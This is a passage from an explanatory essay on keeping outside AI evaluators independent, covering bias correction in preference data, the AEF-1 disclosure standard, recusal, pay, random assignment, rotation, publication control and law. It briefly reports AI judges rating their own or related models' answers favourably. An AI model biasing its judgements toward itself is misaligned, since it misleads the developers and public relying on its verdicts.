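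Relabelling replaces the tied raters' choices with new ones from untied people. It costs the most per comparison but preserves coverage of subjects where tied raters did much of the rating. The developer must relabel all the affected comparisons, or a random sample of them, not just those the home model won. Suppose tied raters chose the home model in 80 of 100 close comparisons, and untied people would split evenly on each one. Relabelling only the 80 would leave the home model with about 40 wins instead of the 50 expected from untied raters, so the results would now be biased against it.

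Any of these corrections should come before the team filters the data for agreement, since filtering can magnify a small bias. Yang and colleagues recommend screening AI judges for bias even earlier, before using their verdicts as preference data.

Once a model has learned from biased comparisons, correcting the data doesn't remove the bias from the model's weights. The developer has to train a new reward model on the corrected data and then use it to retrain the main model.

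The result of that second training run depends on which version of the model it starts from. In the earlier calculation, a style that won 53% of biased comparisons grew from half of the model's answers to about 77%. A corrected reward model would score the two styles equally. If the developer continued training from the biased model, with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point, the style would stay at about 77%, because changing its share would incur the penalty without raising the reward. Restarting from the version before the biased training would keep the style at 50%, but the developer would have to repeat the whole run. Any other models trained on the biased model's answers would need separate correction.

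### Which remedy suits which tie

The best choice depends on whether the evaluator knows about the tie and can find ratings without it:

| Source of bias | First remedy to try | If that isn't possible | Main weakness of the first remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater reacts to a developer's name | Blinding | Random swapping of names | Raters may recognise the style |
| Some human raters have recorded ties | Drop their comparisons involving the home model | Down-weight them or model the tie effect | Other raters may have unrecorded ties |
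| AI judge rates its own or a relative's answers | Leave it out and adjust for leniency | Dilute it in a panel | The remaining judges may share its errors |
| AI judge is related through training data | Leave it out if the data's origin is known | Correct with untied human labels | Developers often keep training data secret |
| All available AI judges have ties | Correct with untied human labels | Use separate criteria and report the remaining risk | Small samples leave wide margins |
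| Model has already learned from biased preferences | Repair the data and retrain from the earlier version | Train further with rewards that counteract the bias | Repeating the training is expensive |

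## Rules that keep evaluators independent

Correcting bias in ratings requires many ratings and at least some raters without ties to the developers being rated. A single report by an outside team on one developer provides neither, so readers depend on rules to keep the evaluators independent. These rules can govern what evaluators disclose, when they recuse themselves, who owns, pays and chooses them, how long they serve, and who controls what they publish.

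### Disclosure under AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, and members helped write AEF-1, the standard they now use to declare themselves independent. One member, SecureBio, states in its published principles that it co-developed and has adopted the standard. New professions often write their own rules because few outsiders understand the work, but the members also have an interest in rules they already meet.

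AEF-1, which includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in, covers the evaluator's access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. Sections 2.2 and 2.4 deal most directly with the evaluator's ties to AI developers. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. More specific items follow, including any stake that the developer or a competitor holds in the evaluator, and whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" either of them.

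Section 2.2 is a ban, but section 2.4 only calls for disclosure, so an evaluator with a serious conflict can satisfy section 2.4 by telling readers about it.

Bak-Coleman's first criticism, made in December 2026, concerns the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer "No", as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic. METR still disclosed the job talks elsewhere, as the broader wording of section 2.4 arguably required. But that wording relies on each evaluator to judge what is relevant, and the checklist for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* left out Tom Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI.

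Section 2.2 has a similar gap. It bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival, which has as much reason to want a bad report as the developer has to want a good one. The evaluator would, however, have to disclose any shares the rival held in it.

Bak-Coleman also finds the standard weak on relatives, friends and donors. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, who still works there, and then assesses the developer with money from their father's charity. The father invests in the developer, and halfway through the assessment the sister offers her brother a job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

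His objection that evaluators may soften a report to be invited back is harder to answer with any form of disclosure. Nearly every evaluator wants that, so readers would learn nothing about a particular report from seeing it disclosed.

After his first essay, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, and he wrote his second about it. The Forum doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the second essay. A partial defence of AEF-1 is that it sets minimum conditions, as its title indicates. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also acknowledges that "far more work will be necessary". Even so, the employment question would be easy to fix by extending it to cover the past few years and any talks about a future job.

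### How other professions ask about ties

Medical and scientific journals already ask about past interests. *PNAS*, a general science journal, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. The standard disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers three years of financial relationships. The committee also recognises that friendships, rivalries and strongly held beliefs can create conflicts. Bak-Coleman points out that the committee's policy is about a page long, so the gaps in AEF-1 aren't due to its length.

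When two American heart associations write treatment guidelines, they count as a conflict of interest a panel member's tie to any company whose product competes with one under discussion. The same rule in AI evaluation would cover an evaluator's funding from a rival of the model's developer.

These policies mostly rely on people to report their own ties and judge whether they are relevant. Under US rules for federally funded health research, someone else judges relevance. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026) shows how RAND applies these rules. Investigators disclose their financial interests, and RAND's lawyers decide which ones are conflicts and plan how to manage them. RAND must also report conflicts to the funding agency and, if it missed one, review the research for bias afterwards. Institutions must accept these duties to keep the grant.

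An AI evaluator with thirty staff could have an outside lawyer or board member review conflict-of-interest disclosures. This would help most with conflicts involving the evaluator's managers. It wouldn't help readers much unless the evaluator also published the reviewer's decisions.

### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure can make biased advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students estimate the value of coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from other students who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. The average results were:

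| Adviser's pay | Value suggested by adviser | Estimator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Rewards high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Rewards high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators discounted the advice more once they knew about the incentive, but not enough, and their answers still rose by $1.33.

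The researchers suggest that some advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, while others may have raised their figures because they expected estimators to discount the advice.

The advisers in that experiment were anonymous students, whereas AI evaluators sign their reports and have reputations to protect. The advisers also couldn't avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Disclosure may therefore work better for ties that people can drop, such as shares, than for those they can't, such as a marriage or a former job.

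Readers may not know how to adjust for a disclosed conflict. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal. Reviewers who received the authors' conflict-of-interest statements rated the manuscripts almost identically to reviewers who didn't. Most readers of an AI safety report have less expertise than those reviewers. They can learn from a disclosure that an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but not whether to adjust a twofold speed-up to 1.9, to 2.5 or not at all.

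The case for disclosing evaluators' ties is stronger when someone can act on the disclosure. A manager can take an evaluator off the team, and a researcher can compare the ratings from evaluators who have ties with everyone else's.

### Recusal

Recusal goes further than disclosure because it removes the conflict. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of the evaluation of that company. Its published norms don't mention friends, former employers or discussions about future jobs. METR's policy covers more kinds of conflict but leaves more to judgement. It commits METR to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest.

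The American Institute of CPAs' code of conduct requires an auditor who is considering a job with a client to tell their firm and step away from the audit until the job is no longer a possibility. A criminal law generally forbids US federal employees from working on a matter that affects the finances of an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. Under either rule, METR's evaluator would have had to leave the Anthropic assessment once the job talks began.

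The heart associations use a weaker form of recusal. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. This keeps the member's expertise available, but the member can still persuade the others. Even full recusal doesn't stop colleagues from favouring applicants with ties to a recused member. The Swedish grant reviewers gave such applicants extra points even though the committee member was absent.

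A wide recusal rule can also exclude many of the people who could do the work. Suppose 60 people are qualified to assess a certain risk, and 30 of them own shares in, or recently worked for, one of six developers, with five people tied to each. Barring people with ties to the developer under assessment would exclude five of them, while also barring people with ties to its competitors would exclude all 30.

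An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting people sell their shares or wait out a fixed period. For example, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI would be hard on people who hold shares in private developers, since they often can't sell when they want to. It would be easier to let them give technical advice, on the record, while others write the conclusions.

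### Ownership and pay

Recusal can't work when the whole organisation has the conflict of interest, so rules on ownership and pay have to cover those cases. The Forum's letter of September 2026 proposes that, at a minimum, embedded evaluators shouldn't belong to or answer to frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept a reward that depends on the findings.

The first condition is broader than section 2.2 of AEF-1 because it covers every frontier AI company, and so rules out control by a rival. It is less clear about small stakes, such as the one Anthropic bought in Goodfire, which wouldn't ordinarily count as ownership.

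The letter's second condition could disqualify some evaluators in the Forum's own field. If Apollo's planned sales of monitoring tools to developers became significant, Apollo couldn't also be an embedded evaluator at the same companies. Sarbanes-Oxley applied the same principle to accountants by forbidding them to sell bookkeeping and several other services to companies they audit.

SecureBio and Apollo both have policies consistent with the third condition, as they refuse pay that depends on results. Their policies on ordinary payment differ. Apollo generally charges the market rate, while METR charges nothing. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, works without payment for others, and discloses which arrangement it used.

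An evaluator reimbursed for its costs has less profit to protect than one paid a market fee, although a small organisation may still need the money to pay its staff. None of these rules addresses donors' outside investments or evaluators' fear of losing the next contract. The letter calls for funding arrangements that would make evaluators confident of staying funded after an unflattering report, but doesn't specify any.

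SecureBio also has rules for cases like FrontierMath, where the company being tested has access to the questions. It keeps some tasks private and checks whether models do unusually well on the tasks it has shared. It withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores, so a developer can't tune a model to specific tasks. These precautions work regardless of the motives of SecureBio's staff, but they protect only tests with fixed tasks, not judgements about whether a company's safety argument is convincing.

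### Who chooses the evaluator

Developers still choose almost all their outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says they may engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. A developer knows when a model is ready to test, but it also knows which evaluators were lenient last time. The September letter calls for companies to rely on independent evaluators but lets them choose which ones.

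The best evidence on changing this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half kept the existing system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

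For the other half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine airborne particles). The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

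Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from choosing more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the first three were always made together. Random assignment removed the auditor's need to please the factory, while the repeat measurements made lying risky. An AI evaluation scheme that copied only the random assignment might achieve much less. The accuracy payments started a year later, but other things may also have changed between the two years.

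The scheme is also harder to apply to AI evaluation than to pollution testing. Engineers can measure the same chimney again, but no instrument can check a verdict that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer. The nearest equivalent is to give a second team the same evidence and have it repeat a random sample of the work without seeing the first team's conclusions. The audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, so a factory couldn't refuse the auditor it was assigned, whereas an AI developer could unless it had agreed in advance to accept the assignment.

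Tech Policy Press' proposal for a common fund borrows from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Developers would pay a levy into the fund instead of paying evaluators a fee, and someone else would hire the evaluators. In the earlier example, a critical report cost an evaluator $100,000 in expected income by making the next contract less likely. Assigning that contract by lottery would remove the loss, because the report could no longer affect who was chosen.

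Evaluators paid from a pool can still depend on the industry as a whole. If developers could vote to cut the levy or appoint the people who run the fund, evaluators might fear offending them as a group. The fund would also have to decide who qualifies for the lottery. A biology laboratory can't assess systems for monitoring AI agents, so each specialism would need its own draw, and some might have only two or three candidates. With two, a developer would still get the evaluator it prefers half the time.

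### Length of service

Rotating evaluators limits how long they have to make friends at a developer or become attached to their own earlier conclusions. It doesn't affect conflicts of interest from shares or fees, and it can make job prospects matter more, because people who know their posting will soon end have to think about their next job.

Financial auditing has used rotation for decades. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand the role to someone else after five years. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change accounting firms after ten years, though member states may allow extensions.

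The evidence that mandatory rotation of audit partners improves audits is mixed. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China made more corrections to companies' draft accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because a successor was about to see the work. But *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used confidential data from the US audit regulator, found no decline in audit quality over a partner's five years and little evidence that bringing in a new partner improved it.

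Changing the whole firm has clearer drawbacks. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client than later. This may be because new auditors miss things, or because troubled companies change auditors more often. In 2003, the US Government Accountability Office reported that most large accounting firms expected the first year of an audit to cost over 20% more than later years.

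AI evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. A team that takes three months to do so would spend a quarter of its time learning if the developer replaced it every year, but about 8% if it stayed for three years. Replacing a few members at a time avoids much of this loss. A team of six that replaces two people a year always has four members with at least a year's experience, yet nobody stays longer than three years.

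Rotating individuals is also more practical than rotating organisations, because there are so few organisations to rotate. But it wouldn't prevent an organisation from becoming attached to a developer that provides much of its work. For now, some postings are too short for familiarity to be the main worry. For example, Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz.

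### Control over publication

An evaluator can reach a fair conclusion and still be unable to publish it. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since the evidence that a model is dangerous may include details of how its developer trains it.

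Later agreements limit this control but don't remove it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and may require only narrowly defined redactions. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

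The September letter goes further and calls for a time limit on redaction and direct communication between evaluators and the company's board. Without a time limit, redaction could delay a report until after the model's release, too late to influence the decision to release it. METR made a similar proposal in October that included timely publication and private interviews with staff, who are more likely to speak openly without a manager in the room.

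SecureBio's principles are in tension with its work at Anthropic. Under those principles, developers may not redact results to hide unfavourable findings, and SecureBio publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate. But in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish, so Anthropic could suppress unfavourable findings without redacting them. Anthropic may never block a critical review, and SecureBio could decline work on these terms, but readers would have no way of learning about a review that Anthropic had blocked.

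The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that researchers avoid contracts with sponsors that interfere with their access to data or their freedom to analyse and publish it. A journal can enforce this by rejecting a paper written under such a contract. But an AI evaluator usually publishes on its own website, so no editor checks the contract.

Evaluators with full publication rights can still choose to leave out unflattering claims, as METR sometimes did in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

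### Voluntary promises and binding law

Most of these rules bind only those who accept them. Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves, and the September letter is a request. In the White House Accord of September 2026, developers voluntarily pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its four embedded assessors, according to ITPro. Mowshowitz thinks those agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, but not Sam Altman's earlier pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. The parties may be able to enforce the agreements against each other, but the agreements give the public no right to an independent assessment.

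Legislation on advanced AI has mostly required developers to disclose outside evaluation rather than undergo it. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly independent audits of the largest models. Its successor, SB 53, passed in 2025 after legislators dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030. It requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved with a new model. In Illinois, a bill introduced in 2025, HB 3506, proposed a yearly report by a reputable third-party auditor, but requiring a good reputation doesn't by itself prevent an auditor from owning shares in the developer.

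Some related laws define independence more strictly. New York City requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of software they use to screen job candidates. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for yearly audits of how they manage risks.

| Rule | What it requires on independence | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An "independent" outside auditor or evaluator | No |
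| September 2026 letter | No ownership or control by AI companies, other significant business with them or pay tied to findings | No |
| California's SB 53 | Openness about the use of outside evaluators | Yes, for large developers |
| New York City's hiring law | No part in making or using the software, and no job or significant financial interest during the audit | Yes, for employers |
| Digital Services Act | No related non-audit services for a year before or after, no more than ten years in a row, no pay tied to results | Yes, for very large platforms |

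The New York rule has the same weakness as AEF-1, because it covers jobs an auditor holds during the audit but not before or after. It also shows that a legal duty can have little effect without enforcement. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues found published audits from only 18 of the 391 employers they checked. Employers could decide that their software fell outside the law, so a missing audit doesn't necessarily prove a violation.

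The Digital Services Act comes closest to addressing the criticisms of AEF-1. It covers business between the auditor and the platform before and after the audit, though not an individual auditor's job negotiations, and it requires auditor rotation. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

For the most advanced AI models, the EU relies on a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outside evaluators test such models, in addition to their own tests. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires developers to evaluate these models and reduce serious risks, and following the code is one way to show they have done so. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*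 reports on a workshop the EU's AI Office held on who should count as qualified and independent.

The code has two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searches early for a qualified independent evaluator, for example through a public call, and finds none. The second exception is hard to avoid while so few people can do the work. With this exception in place, disqualifying more evaluators through a stricter definition of independence could leave some models with no outside evaluation.
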